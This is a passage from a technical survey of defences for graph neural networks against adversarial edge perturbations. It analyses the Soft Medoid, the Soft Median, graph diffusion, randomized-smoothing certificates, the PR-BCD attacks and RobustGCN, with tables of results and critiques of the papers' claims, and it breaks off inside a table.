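For clean inputs that all lie at zero, a value is easy to derive. This is a calculation made here, not a result from the paper. With $S = 0$, a false input at distance $d$ has at most $e^{-(c-m)d/T}$ times the weight of a clean one, and each clean input has a weight of at most $1/c$. The $m$ false inputs together therefore shift the result by at most $\frac mc\, d\, e^{-(c-m)d/T}$ if they share the distance $d$. This expression is largest at $d = T/(c-m)$, and the same maximum applies to each false input separately when their distances differ. Hence

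$$\lVert t_{\text{SM}}\rVert \;\le\; \frac{m}{c}\cdot\frac{T}{e\,(c-m)}, \qquad m < c,$$

where $e \approx 2.718$. The bound is proportional to $T$, although the breakdown point doesn't depend on $T$. For five clean inputs and one false one, it is about $0.018\,T$. With four false ones it is $0.29\,T$, which allows a shift of 5.9 at $T = 20$.

(The paper's appendix does mention a loose guarantee, $n+1$ times the largest norm among the clean inputs. In this case it would be zero, which cannot be right for $T > 0$. It follows an older argument about estimators that minimise the total distance exactly.)

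The formula applies only approximately to the running example because the clean values are slightly spread out, but the effect of the temperature is clear. Each false edge adds another −6.

| False edges | Mean | Soft Medoid, T = 20 | Soft Medoid, T = 1 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.17 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 2 | −1.00 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 3 | −1.63 | −0.66 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
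| 4 | −2.11 | −1.59 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 5 | −2.50 | −2.57 | −3.51 | −2.60 |

At $T = 20$, three false edges change the class even though false inputs are still a minority. The estimator has not broken down, because moving the false values to −6,000 would bring the result back to about 1.0, but an attacker would avoid such extreme values. At $T = 1$, the Soft Medoid stays closer to 1.0 than the median does, up to the fifth false edge.

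Geisler and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with 50 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution. With outliers at distance 1,000, a high temperature gave a smaller error than the exact medoid because the estimator effectively averaged the clean points. With outliers at distance 10 and a large corrupted share, a high temperature gave a larger error. The formula gives a similar value for the most harmful distance, $100/(30-20) = 10$, if 20 of the 50 points are corrupted and $T = 100$.

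A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, objected that in practice an attacker usually needs to shift the output by only a limited amount, and the calculation supports this objection.

### Edge weights and the top-k shortcut

A GCN gives its neighbours unequal weights $a_i$, and the Soft Medoid takes them into account in two places:

$$t_{\text{WSM}}(X, a) = \frac{\sum_j a_j}{\sum_j s_j a_j}\sum_i s_i\, a_i\, x_i, \qquad s_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac1T \sum_j a_j \lVert x_j - x_i\rVert\right).$$

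The weights inside the exponential give heavily weighted neighbours more influence on where the centre is. The weights outside it ensure that a very high $T$ gives the GCN's weighted sum. The fraction in front keeps the total weight the same as in the GCN.

The proof extends to weighted inputs by duplication. An input with three times the weight of another is replaced by three copies of itself, and the unweighted theorem applies to the copies. The guarantee therefore requires the total weight of the false edges, not their number, to be smaller than that of the clean inputs.

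With GCN weights, an attacker can exceed this limit with a minority of the edges. Suppose a target has four neighbours with 27 links each, and the attacker connects it to two nodes that previously had a single link. The target now has $d_v = 7$. Its own vector gets a weight of $1/7$ and each genuine neighbour gets $1/\sqrt{7 \cdot 28} = 1/14$, for a clean total of 0.429. Each false neighbour gets $1/\sqrt{7 \cdot 3} = 0.218$, for a total of 0.436, so two false inputs out of seven are enough to void the guarantee. Four such neighbours are unusual in a citation graph, but attackers do prefer nodes with few links.

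The weighted formula also changes the meaning of the temperature. If the weights add up to one, the sum in the exponential is an average distance instead of a total. For six equal weights, $T = 50$ in the weighted formula is the same as $T = 300$ in the unweighted one. With a false share $\epsilon$ of the weight, the bound for coinciding clean inputs becomes

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}\cdot\frac{T}{e\,(1-2\epsilon)},$$

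or $0.11\,T$ for one false input in six.

The Soft Medoid can also be slow to compute, because it needs the distance between every pair of a node's inputs. Computing time grows with the square of the node's degree, and real graphs usually have a few nodes with very many links. Geisler and colleagues therefore keep only the $k$ neighbours with the largest weights, which limits the computing time to the order of $nk^2$ for $n$ nodes. The theorem then applies to the remaining inputs.

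Even so, the Soft Medoid slows training considerably. On Cora ML, a training epoch took 41.2 milliseconds, compared with 5.1 for a GCN. On the denser graph that the best version uses, the times were 210.9 and 7.1 milliseconds. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) introduced a successor, the Soft Median, which needs less computation and has the same breakdown point.

### Graph diffusion

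A robust estimator has few values to compare when a node has only one or two neighbours. Geisler and colleagues therefore combined the Soft Medoid with graph diffusion (GDC), a preprocessing step that replaces the edges with weighted links to many nearby nodes. *Diffusion Improves Graph Learning* (Klicpera, Weißenberger and Günnemann, 2019) had introduced GDC for a different purpose, to improve accuracy on graphs with noisy edges.

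The version used here computes personalized PageRank weights. Imagine a random walk that starts at the target node. Before each step it stops with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise it moves on to a random neighbour. The weight of a link to another node is the probability that the walk stops there. If $P$ is the matrix of step probabilities, all the weights together are

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \alpha(1-\alpha)^k P^k.$$

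Nearly every entry of this matrix is positive, so the method keeps only the largest ones for each node and normalises the result. Geisler and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.15$ and kept 64 entries per node on Cora ML and Citeseer and 32 on PubMed. A node with two neighbours can therefore receive dozens of inputs, most of them from nodes it isn't directly connected to. These extra inputs help only if nearby nodes tend to share a class, an assumption that Klicpera and colleagues describe as the method's main limitation.

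A false edge still carries weight after diffusion. If the target in the running example has four genuine neighbours and one false one, 17% of the walks (0.85 × 1/5) cross the false edge on their first step. This is almost the same as the false neighbour's share in a plain average of six inputs (1/6). A false edge can also bring in several nodes, because the walk continues on the other side. Diffusion gives a robust estimator more clean points for locating the centre, but it should make little difference to a mean.

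### Randomized-smoothing certificates

Geisler and colleagues measured robustness mainly with certificates, guarantees that no change within a given budget alters a prediction. They used a method that works for any classifier, from *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020).

The method builds a smoothed classifier from the trained model. It makes thousands of noisy copies of the graph, deleting each existing edge with probability $p_-$ and adding each missing edge with probability $p_+$. The trained model classifies the node in every copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the majority vote. Separate probabilities are necessary because graphs are sparse. Bojchevski and colleagues calculate that flipping every entry of Cora ML's adjacency matrix with 1% probability would add about 28 random edges per node.

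Suppose the noise adds each missing edge with probability 0.001 and deletes nothing, and an attacker adds one edge. One in a thousand noisy copies of the clean graph contains this edge by chance, and these copies follow the same distribution as noisy copies of the attacked graph. In the worst case, all the wrong votes come from these copies. If fewer than half of them produce wrong votes, the right class keeps its majority on the attacked graph too. To guarantee this, the right class must win more than 99.95% of the votes on the clean graph.

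The requirement is much milder for deletions. If the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.4 and adds none, 40% of the copies lack the edge the attacker wants to remove. The wrong votes must stay below half of that share, or 20%, so just over 80% of the votes are enough.

Geisler and colleagues used these two probabilities, 0.001 for additions and 0.4 for deletions, with 10,000 copies and a confidence level of 95%. For two added edges, one copy in a million contains both by chance, and 10,000 copies are too few to establish that wrong votes are rarer than half that rate. The addition-only test can therefore certify at most one added edge. This limit comes from the noise and would apply to any model. The edge may be anywhere in the graph, so the guarantee covers indirect attacks.

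### Certificates on Cora ML

Geisler and colleagues count a node as certified for a budget if the smoothed classifier classifies it correctly and no attack within that budget can change the prediction. Their score is the sum of the certified shares over all budgets, minus the share for a budget of zero, which is the accuracy. In the next table, the first column of scores covers attacks that can both add and delete edges. The addition-only column gives the share of nodes certified against any single added edge, since its only possible budget is one edge.

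This test used the larger version of Cora ML, with 20 training labels per class and three runs per model. APPNP first predicts a class from each node's own features and then averages the predictions with PageRank weights. GAT learns its neighbour weights, and SVD GCN replaces the graph with a simplified, low-rank version.

| Model | Add and delete | Add only | Delete only | Features | Clean accuracy |
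|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 1.84 | 0.21 | 4.42 | 5.73 | 82.3% |
| GCN with diffusion | 1.98 | 0.20 | 4.33 | 5.80 | 83.5% |
| APPNP | 3.37 | 0.39 | 4.61 | 5.57 | 84.1% |
| GAT | 1.26 | 0.07 | 4.03 | 5.83 | 80.6% |
| SVD GCN | 0.84 | 0.08 | 2.39 | 5.51 | 77.2% |
| Jaccard GCN | 0.86 | 0.01 | 4.39 | 5.59 | 77.5% |
| RobustGCN | 1.46 | 0.12 | 3.99 | 4.64 | 79.3% |
| Soft Medoid, no diffusion, T = 50 | 1.86 | 0.21 | 4.44 | 5.68 | 82.3% |
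| Element-wise median with diffusion | 2.38 | 0.32 | 4.61 | 4.66 | 80.1% |
| Medoid with diffusion | 4.05 | 0.51 | 4.62 | 1.98 | 72.4% |
| Soft Medoid with diffusion, T = 1 | 4.31 | 0.52 | 4.71 | 5.07 | 82.3% |
| Soft Medoid with diffusion, T = 0.5 | 5.07 | 0.60 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 79.5% |
| Soft Medoid with diffusion, T = 0.2 | 5.60 | 0.66 | 4.91 | 2.90 | 77.0% |

The Soft Medoid with diffusion at $T = 0.2$ scores 5.60, three times the GCN's score, and protects 66% of the nodes against any single added edge, compared with 21% for the GCN. Its clean accuracy is about five points lower. At $T = 1$ the accuracy equals the GCN's and the score is still 4.31, which is probably the better trade-off for most uses. The score peaks near $T = 0.2$. Geisler and colleagues suspect that at lower temperatures the estimator's output depends on only one input.

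Diffusion alone raises the score from 1.84 to only 1.98, and the Soft Medoid alone to only 1.86. The table's only Soft Medoid entry without diffusion uses $T = 50$, a temperature at which the estimator is almost a mean, so this result does not show that robust aggregation is useless without diffusion. In the running example, with six equal weights, the estimator would give −0.08, and one false edge would change the class, as it does with a GCN.

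The gains were largest for poorly connected nodes. Among nodes with at most two neighbours, the addition-only test certified around half when the model used the Soft Medoid and diffusion, and almost none for the other models. Results were similar on the other graphs, with the combined score rising from 1.24 to 4.69 on Citeseer, where accuracy barely changed, and from 3.23 to 6.07 on PubMed.

APPNP deserves more attention than the paper gives it. It has the best clean accuracy in the table, and although it has no robust estimator, its score of 3.37 beats all three existing defences and the median with diffusion.

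These certificates hold only for the smoothed classifier, not for the trained model by itself. The smoothed classifier needs 10,000 predictions from the trained model to make one of its own. The paper justifies the comparison by arguing that smoothing can give good certificates only if the underlying model copes well with small random changes.

The certificates are computed only from the votes and do not follow from the breakdown theorem. The method would work the same way for a model with a breakdown point of zero. The theorem gives the Soft Medoid a breakdown point of one half at both $T = 0.2$ and $T = 50$, but at $T = 50$ its score is practically the same as the GCN's.

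The noise itself more likely explains the good scores. At a probability of 0.001, it adds about 2.8 random edges to each of the 2,810 nodes, and a model needs nearly unanimous votes despite them. Such a test favors an estimator that is insensitive to a few scattered outliers.

### Transfer attacks

Geisler and colleagues also tested the unsmoothed models with transfer attacks from an undefended GCN. Dice randomly deletes edges within classes and adds edges between classes. The FGSM-like attack greedily makes the change that most increases the test loss. All the attacks except Metattack are evasion attacks. The first four columns of scores give the accuracy on Cora ML after changes to 25% of the edges, and the last gives the share of targets on which Nettack failed.

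| Model | Dice | FGSM-like | PGD | Metattack | Nettack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 78.5% | 65.5% | 61.9% | 38.3% | 18% |
| GCN with diffusion | 78.9% | 65.7% | 62.4% | 34.2% | 15% |
| Jaccard GCN | 77.7% | 66.2% | 62.6% | 41.5% | 26% |
| SVD GCN | 71.0% | 67.7% | 64.1% | 49.6% | 64% |
| Soft Medoid with diffusion, T = 1 | 80.1% | 67.9% | 65.6% | 43.3% | 54% |
| Soft Medoid with diffusion, T = 0.2 | 77.7% | 70.2% | 71.9% | 47.4% | 62% |

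Under PGD, the Soft Medoid at $T = 0.2$ is ten points more accurate than the GCN. With 10% of the edges changed, the lead is only three points (75.5% versus 72.4%), because the Soft Medoid is less accurate on the clean graph. SVD GCN does slightly better against Metattack and Nettack, though Geisler and colleagues note that it was designed specifically to resist Nettack.

None of these attacks used knowledge of the Soft Medoid. The same NeurIPS reviewer asked for an attack that did, and suggested exploiting the estimator's larger bias for outliers at moderate distances. The published paper contains no such experiment. Unlike the median, the Soft Medoid is differentiable, so a gradient-based attack on it should be fairly straightforward. The accuracies in the table are upper bounds, and the paper doesn't indicate how loose they are.

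### Weaker protection against changed features

The Soft Medoid gains resistance to false edges but loses resistance to changed node features. On Cora ML, the certificate score for features falls from 5.73 for the GCN to 2.90 for the Soft Medoid at $T = 0.2$, and to 1.98 for the exact medoid. This is plausibly because a low temperature puts most of the weight on a few central inputs, so changing their features affects the output more than it would in a broad average.

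Geisler and colleagues describe this trade-off as very consistent, but on Citeseer the Soft Medoid with diffusion at $T = 0.5$ scores higher than the GCN for both features (4.55 compared with 4.43) and edges (3.62 compared with 1.24). Diffusion probably explains part of this, since adding it to the GCN raises the feature score to 5.21.

They also tested a variant that leaves out the edge weights outside the exponential and uses $T = 10$. On Cora ML its feature score is 7.15, the highest of any model, but its edge score drops to 1.12, below the undefended GCN's.

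## Soft Median and its tests on large graphs

The Soft Medoid compares every input of a node with every other, which takes a lot of computation for nodes with many neighbours. In 2021 Geisler and five co-authors introduced the Soft Median, which compares each input only with the element-wise median and weights it according to its distance from that median. Their paper, *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, also presented attacks that run on much larger graphs than before. The largest graph in its experiments has 111 million nodes, while researchers at the time often counted PubMed, with 19,717 nodes, as a large graph.

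### From the median to a weighted average

Suppose a node receives the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ over edges with weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$. The Soft Median first takes a weighted median in each coordinate. It sorts the values and picks the one at which the accumulated edge weight reaches half the total. The resulting vector $\bar x$ serves only as a reference point.

The next step measures the distance $c_i = \lVert x_i - \bar x\rVert$ of each input from this point, and a softmax turns the distances into weights:

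$$s_i = \frac{\exp\left(-c_i/(T\sqrt d)\right)}{\sum_q \exp\left(-c_q/(T\sqrt d)\right)}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates. Distances between vectors tend to grow with $\sqrt d$, so dividing by it keeps the meaning of the temperature $T$ similar for wide and narrow layers. The last step multiplies these weights by the edge weights and rescales the result to the total weight that a GCN would use:

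$$t(X, a) = \frac{\sum_j a_j}{\sum_j s_j a_j}\sum_i s_i\, a_i\, x_i.$$

At a very high $T$, the Soft Median is the GCN's weighted sum. As $T$ goes to zero, the output becomes the single input closest to the median. At intermediate values of $T$, every input receives some gradient during training, unlike with a plain median.

In the running example with one false edge and equal edge weights, the median is 0.95.

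| Input | Distance to the median | Weight at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 19.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 21.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 21.6% |
| 1.1 | 0.15 | 19.5% |
| 1.2 | 0.25 | 17.7% |
| −6 | 6.95 | 0.02% |
| **Soft Median** | | **0.99** |

The result is closer to the clean mean of 1.0 than the median is. It also hardly depends on how the software computes the median of six values. Using the lower middle value, 0.9, as the reference point still gives 0.99.

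With equal edge weights, the Soft Median's output, like the Soft Medoid's, stays in the convex hull of the inputs even when $\bar x$ lies outside it.

### Why the breakdown point is one half

The Soft Median has the same breakdown point as the Soft Medoid at every finite temperature. The proof is shorter because most of it follows from the breakdown point of the median.

If fewer than half of the inputs are false, the median in each coordinate lies between the smallest and largest clean values. The reference point $\bar x$ is therefore inside the box that the clean inputs span, wherever the attacker puts the false ones. No clean input can be farther from $\bar x$ than the length of the box's diagonal, so the exponential term of each clean input has a fixed lower bound. As a false input moves away from the box, its influence on the output vanishes for the same reason as in the Soft Medoid.

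When half of the inputs are false, the attacker can move the median out of the box. The clean inputs are then no closer to the median than the false ones, and the output moves with the false inputs. With edge weights, the duplication argument from the Soft Medoid applies again, so the guarantee is about the false edges' share of the total weight.

As with the Soft Medoid, the theorem does not say how far a minority of false edges can move the result. A bound is easy to derive for the simple case in which $c$ clean inputs all lie at zero, although the paper does not give one. The median is then exactly zero. A false input at distance $p$ has $e^{-p/(T\sqrt d)}$ times the weight of a clean one, and $m$ false inputs can shift the result by at most

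$$\frac{m}{c}\cdot\frac{T\sqrt d}{e}, \qquad m < c.$$

The Soft Medoid's bound has an extra $c - m$ in the denominator, which makes the bound larger as the false inputs approach a majority. The bounds differ because the Soft Medoid weights each input by its total distance to the other inputs, while the Soft Median uses its distance to the median. In the Soft Medoid, several false inputs in the same place therefore reduce one another's total distance and raise one another's weights, whereas in the Soft Median they can gain weight only by moving the median.

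The Soft Median and the Soft Medoid need different temperatures for a fair comparison, because the total distance used by the Soft Medoid is several times larger than the distance to the median used by the Soft Median. In the next table, $T = 5$ for the Soft Median and $T = 20$ for the Soft Medoid give the same result for one false edge.

| False edges | Soft Medoid, T = 20 | Soft Median, T = 5 | Soft Median, T = 1 | Median |
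|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 3 | −0.66 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 4 | −1.59 | −0.24 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 5 | −2.57 | −2.57 | −2.84 | −2.60 |

With three false edges, the Soft Median at $T = 5$ gives the right class, but the Soft Medoid at the matching temperature does not. Both estimates still drift as the share of false edges grows. RUNG, a later design, tries to remove this bias.

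On real data, the Soft Median's advantage over a weighted sum is much smaller than the breakdown points suggest. The team attacked a GCN that uses diffusion and measured how far the nodes' vectors moved after the first aggregation. With the Soft Median at $T = 0.2$, they moved about 20% less than with the weighted sum. The Soft Medoid reduced the movement further, but its accuracy under attack was not consistently better.

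The Soft Median also did well in the randomized-smoothing test that Geisler and colleagues had used for the Soft Medoid. With diffusion, its combined score for added and deleted edges was 5.7 on Cora ML and 4.43 on Citeseer, compared with 5.5 and 3.64 for the Soft Medoid, and its clean accuracy was about two points higher on both graphs.

### Computing cost

After diffusion, each node in these experiments keeps 64 links. For 64 inputs, the Soft Medoid needs 2,016 pairwise distances, while the Soft Median needs 64 distances and one median per coordinate. For $n$ nodes with $k$ links each, memory use falls from the order of $nk^2$ to $nk$, the same order as for a plain sum.

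The saving matters on the arXiv graph, a citation network of 169,343 papers. The team had to shrink the Soft Medoid network to fit it into memory, and its clean accuracy was only 56.7%, compared with 66.6% for the Soft Median and 70.6% for an undefended GCN. On Products, a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products, memory also limited the Soft Median with diffusion. It had to use smaller hidden layers than the other models and lost almost ten points of clean accuracy.

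For large graphs, the team therefore also put the Soft Median into PPRGo, an existing network that needs only one aggregation. PPRGo first computes a vector from each node's own features and then sums the vectors of the nodes with the largest personalized PageRank weights. Replacing this sum with the Soft Median adds little computing time. During an attack on Products, one step took 4.3 seconds with the Soft Median and 3.3 seconds without it, and on the largest graph there was practically no difference.

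### Attacks that fit in memory

Testing a defence on large graphs requires an attack that can run on them. PGD, the gradient attack of Xu, Chen and colleagues, stores a value for every possible edge, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes.

| Graph | Nodes | Size of the full adjacency matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 2,810 | 32 MB |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 1.6 GB |
| arXiv | 169,343 | 115 GB |
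| Products | 2,449,029 | 24 TB |
| Papers100M | 111,059,956 | 49 PB |

PGD needs several such matrices at once, which the team extrapolated would take about a terabyte for arXiv. Their own attack, Projected Randomized Block Coordinate Descent (PR-BCD), needed 4.3 GB. It relies on the final answer being sparse, since the attacker may change only a small share of the edges.

PR-BCD draws a random block of possible edge changes (ten million on arXiv) and applies the PGD update only to these. It keeps the changes that look useful, replaces the rest with new random ones and repeats. After several hundred rounds it stops replacing them, refines the remaining values and converts them to discrete edge changes. On small graphs it did about as much damage as PGD. The block size mattered more on large graphs, though running the attack for longer partly made up for a small block.

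The greedy version, GR-BCD, also works on random blocks, but in each round it makes the changes with the largest gradients, until the budget is used up. It needs even less memory and has no learning rate to tune, but it rarely reverses a change, even if later changes make it useless.

### What the attack should maximise

An attacker who wants to lower accuracy needs a smooth quantity to maximise, because accuracy has no useful gradient. Most global attacks used the average cross-entropy loss, where each node's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. The attacker can raise this loss by lowering that probability further for nodes that are already misclassified. The team often saw the loss rise during an attack while accuracy stayed the same.

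The Carlini–Wagner loss, another common choice, ignores nodes that are already misclassified but doesn't favour those close to the decision boundary. In the worst case, the attacker uses the whole budget on confidently classified nodes and changes none of their predictions.

For PR-BCD, the team chose

$$\tanh\left(\max_{c\ne c^*} z_c - z_{c^*}\right),$$

where $z_{c^*}$ is the model's score for the true class and the maximum runs over the scores of the other classes. This function is steepest at the class boundary and flattens out on both sides, so the budget goes mainly to nodes that are close to changing class. For the greedy attacks they used a masked cross-entropy, which counts only the nodes that the model still classifies correctly.

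The masked version worked poorly with PGD. Once a node is misclassified, the edges responsible no longer get any gradient, but the projection back to the budget keeps lowering their values. The node can then return to its true class, and the attack has to flip it again. The tanh loss avoids this by pushing each node some way past the decision boundary.

The choice of attack loss had a large effect. With changes to 10% of the edges of Cora ML, a greedy attack using cross-entropy lowered an undefended GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 73.6%. The masked loss lowered it to 64.1%, about twice the drop. PGD lowered accuracy to 75.1% with the Carlini–Wagner loss, 72.0% with cross-entropy and 66.2% with tanh. Earlier global evaluations that used the weaker losses may therefore have overstated robustness, apart from the question of transfer.

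### Global transfer attacks up to 2.4 million nodes

The main global experiments used transfer attacks from an undefended GCN. The next table gives accuracy after PR-BCD changed 10% of the edges, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Cora ML | PubMed | arXiv | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 64.5% (82.7%) | 62.0% (78.1%) | 23.5% (70.6%) | 46.5% (75.1%) |
| GCN with diffusion | 67.4% (84.2%) | 64.5% (78.1%) | 29.7% (70.1%) | 52.1% (73.6%) |
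| PPRGo | 70.0% (82.6%) | 65.8% (76.5%) | 50.7% (69.9%) | 67.2% (75.7%) |
| Soft Medoid with diffusion | 76.1% (81.9%) | 71.1% (77.4%) | 46.0% (56.7%) | not run |
| Soft Median with diffusion | 75.2% (82.4%) | 70.8% (76.9%) | 42.0% (66.6%) | 58.0% (65.6%) |
| Soft Median in PPRGo | 77.0% (82.1%) | 69.2% (77.6%) | 56.7% (68.4%) | 69.5% (74.9%) |

With the Soft Median, PPRGo loses about five points on both Cora ML and Products, while the GCN loses 18 and 29. Much of this difference comes from PPRGo itself. On Products, plain PPRGo already reaches 67.2%, 21 points more than the GCN, and the Soft Median adds just over two points. On Cora ML and arXiv, the Soft Median adds six or seven.

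The undefended GCN does badly on the large graphs. On Products, changing about 2% of the edges lowers its accuracy to below 60%, roughly the accuracy of a model that uses only each product's own features.

The team suspected that larger graphs are generally more fragile, but the global results do not clearly support this. The GCN loses 67% of its accuracy on arXiv and 38% on Products, although Products has fourteen times as many nodes. The attacker also has an advantage on arXiv because the budget is a share of all the edges, while only 29% of the nodes are in the test set, so more changes are available per test node.

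Transfer also affects which loss works best. The tanh loss does the most damage to the GCN on which PGD computes the edges, but edges computed with ordinary cross-entropy did more damage to the Soft Median. At 25% of the edges on Cora ML, they lowered the accuracy of the Soft Median with diffusion to 68.4%, compared with 71.6% for tanh. This may be because cross-entropy pushes nodes so far past the GCN's class boundary that they also cross the defended model's boundary. The main comparison used tanh, so it slightly favours the defence.

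### Global adaptive attacks on two small graphs

The team also attacked the Soft Median directly on Cora ML and Citeseer, taking gradients through the whole defended model, including the diffusion step. The next table shows the Cora ML results, with edges that the attacker computed separately for each model. The first three result columns are for PR-BCD and the last is for GR-BCD.

| Edges changed | GCN | GCN with diffusion | Soft Median with diffusion | Soft Median with diffusion, GR-BCD |
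|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 79.6% | 80.7% |
| 5% | 70.4% | 71.1% | 73.5% | 77.3% |
| 10% | 63.5% | 64.5% | 69.0% | 74.9% |
| 25% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 61.5% | 69.2% |
| 50% | 30.9% | 45.7% | 56.4% | 64.8% |
| 100% | 14.1% | 40.0% | 52.3% | 60.3% |

At a budget of 10%, the transfer attack lowered the Soft Median's accuracy by 7.2 points. The adaptive attack lowers it by 13.4 points, and the Soft Median's lead over the GCN shrinks from 10.7 points to 5.5. With 1% of the edges changed, it has no real advantage over either undefended model. The Soft Median clearly still helps at larger budgets, but about half of its apparent benefit at 10% came from testing it with edge changes designed to attack another model.

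The choice of attack matters just as much. PR-BCD and the greedy attack, GR-BCD, are about equally strong against the GCN. Against the Soft Median at a budget of 10%, GR-BCD leaves 74.9% accuracy and PR-BCD leaves 69.0%. Someone who compared the attacks only on a GCN would see no reason to prefer PR-BCD, and if they then tested the Soft Median only with GR-BCD, they would overestimate its accuracy by about six points. The paper's statement that the Soft Median is four to five times as accurate as a GCN at a budget of 100% fits only the GR-BCD results. Under PR-BCD on Cora ML, the ratio is 3.7.

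A model that ignores the graph has an accuracy of around 60% on Cora ML. The GCN falls to this level soon after 10% of the edges are changed, and the Soft Median falls below it somewhere between 25% and 50%. Beyond these points, discarding the edges would give better accuracy.

The diffusion step limited these adaptive attacks to small graphs. The attacker has to know how each edge change alters the PageRank weights of all the nodes, and the team knew of no efficient PageRank code that provides gradients for so many nodes at once. They therefore inverted a matrix with one row and one column per node, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of nodes. The inverse is also generally dense, even when the original matrix is sparse. For arXiv, the inverse alone would take up about 115 GB, as much as a dense adjacency matrix.

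Attacking a version without diffusion would avoid the problem, but *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* warns, without giving figures, that the Soft Median would then lose much of its robustness. This is consistent with the results for the Soft Medoid and implies that the defence needs both diffusion and the Soft Median. At a budget of 10%, diffusion without the Soft Median gains only one point over the GCN in the adaptive test. The accuracies on PubMed, arXiv and Products are therefore only upper bounds on accuracy under an informed global attack. On Cora ML, the corresponding bound was six points too high.

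### Local adaptive attacks up to 111 million nodes

Adaptive attacks on a single node require much less computation. If the attacker changes only the target's own links, only one row changes in the matrix used to compute the PageRank weights. The Sherman-Morrison formula then gives the new weights without another matrix inversion, and the result has usable gradients. Since PPRGo performs a single aggregation over a limited number of nodes, the amount of computation no longer depends on the size of the graph.

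For each graph, the team chose 40 correctly classified targets: the ten with the highest confidence, the ten with the lowest and twenty at random. The table gives the share of predictions that PR-BCD changed. The budget is a share of the target's degree.

| Graph | Budget | GCN | PPRGo | Soft Median in PPRGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 50% | 64.2% | 42.5% | 33.3% |
| Cora ML | 100% | 95.8% | 58.3% | 41.7% |
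| Citeseer | 50% | 65.8% | 49.2% | 35.8% |
| Citeseer | 100% | 85.0% | 60.0% | 51.7% |
| Products | 50% | 99.2% | 92.5% | 14.2% |
| Products | 100% | 99.2% | 95.0% | 25.0% |
| Papers100M | 50% | not run | 87.5% | 27.5% |
| Papers100M | 100% | not run | 97.5% | 30.0% |

These are the strongest results for the Soft Median. On the two small graphs, it improves moderately on PPRGo. On the large ones, plain PPRGo fails almost completely, while replacing its sum with the Soft Median protects most of the targets. The rest of the network is the same, so this protection comes from the estimator.

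The paper's main text and conclusion report an even better result for Products, a fall in the success rate from around 90% to 1%, but the detailed results in the appendix show 14.2% for the same budget. The only value near 1% at that budget is for the random Dice attack, so the 1% figure may come from a mix-up between the two attacks.

Local transfer attacks again made the defence look more robust than PR-BCD did. On Cora ML at a budget of 50%, Nettack changed 21.7% of the Soft Median's predictions, while PR-BCD changed 33.3%.

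The small samples are a reason to treat the large-graph figures with caution. Papers100M has a single run with 40 targets, so each target counts for 2.5 percentage points, and a success rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

The attack also searched only part of the large graphs. On Cora ML, a block of 10,000 candidates covers every node the attacker could link to the target. On Products, 30 rounds with blocks of 20,000 cover at most a quarter of the nodes. On Papers100M, 30 rounds with blocks of 2,500 cover at most 75,000 nodes, less than 0.1% of the graph. This was enough to fool plain PPRGo, and the team found 30 rounds sufficient. With a robust estimator, however, fewer edges are harmful, and a search that examines one node in 1,500 could easily miss them.

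The temperature $T$ also needs tuning for each graph. The team usually chose 0.2 or 0.5 for the small graphs and higher values for larger ones. On Papers100M, lowering $T$ at first made the model more robust but slightly reduced its clean accuracy, and lowering it further reduced both robustness and clean accuracy. They recommend tuning the undefended model first and then lowering $T$ step by step until robustness starts to fall or the loss of accuracy becomes unacceptable.

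## RobustGCN and variance-based weighting

The median and related soft estimators compare a node's inputs with one another and discount those far from the rest. RobustGCN, often shortened to RGCN, instead predicts how uncertain each node's vector is and gives uncertain nodes less influence on their neighbours. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), two years before MedianGCN. They knew of no earlier attempt to make GCNs robust to attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues classify it as probabilistic edge weighting, separately from the robust aggregations.

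### Gaussian nodes and their weights

A GCN stores one number per node and hidden coordinate. RobustGCN stores two, a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma$, which together describe a Gaussian distribution. (The paper writes $\sigma$ for the variance itself, not for its square root.) The first layer computes both from the node's own features $x$:

$$\mu = \mathrm{ELU}(x W_\mu), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{ReLU}(x W_\sigma).$$

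$W_\mu$ and $W_\sigma$ are separate learned matrices. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, which keeps the variances from being negative. ELU leaves positive numbers unchanged and maps negative ones to values between −1 and 0.

When a node $u$ passes its vector on, the next layer multiplies each coordinate by a weight that shrinks as the variance grows:

$$\alpha_u = \exp(-\gamma\,\sigma_u).$$

At $\gamma = 1$, the value in the original experiments, a variance of zero gives a weight of 1 and a variance of one gives 0.37. The receiving node $v$ adds up

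$$\mu_v = \sum_u \frac{\alpha_u\,\mu_u}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}, \qquad \sigma_v = \sum_u \frac{\alpha_u^2\,\sigma_u}{d_u d_v},$$

where $u$ runs over $v$ and its neighbours. The mean is the GCN's weighted sum with the extra factor $\alpha_u$. The variance follows from the rule for sums of independent Gaussian variables, in which every weight enters squared. Learned matrices and activations then turn these sums into the node's new mean and variance. Neighbours are not really independent, because two papers that cite the same third paper share an input after one aggregation. Zhu and colleagues assume independence to keep the calculation tractable.

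Suppose a node receives one coordinate from two senders, each with a degree weight of 1/2.

| Sender | Mean | Variance | Weight at γ = 1 | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
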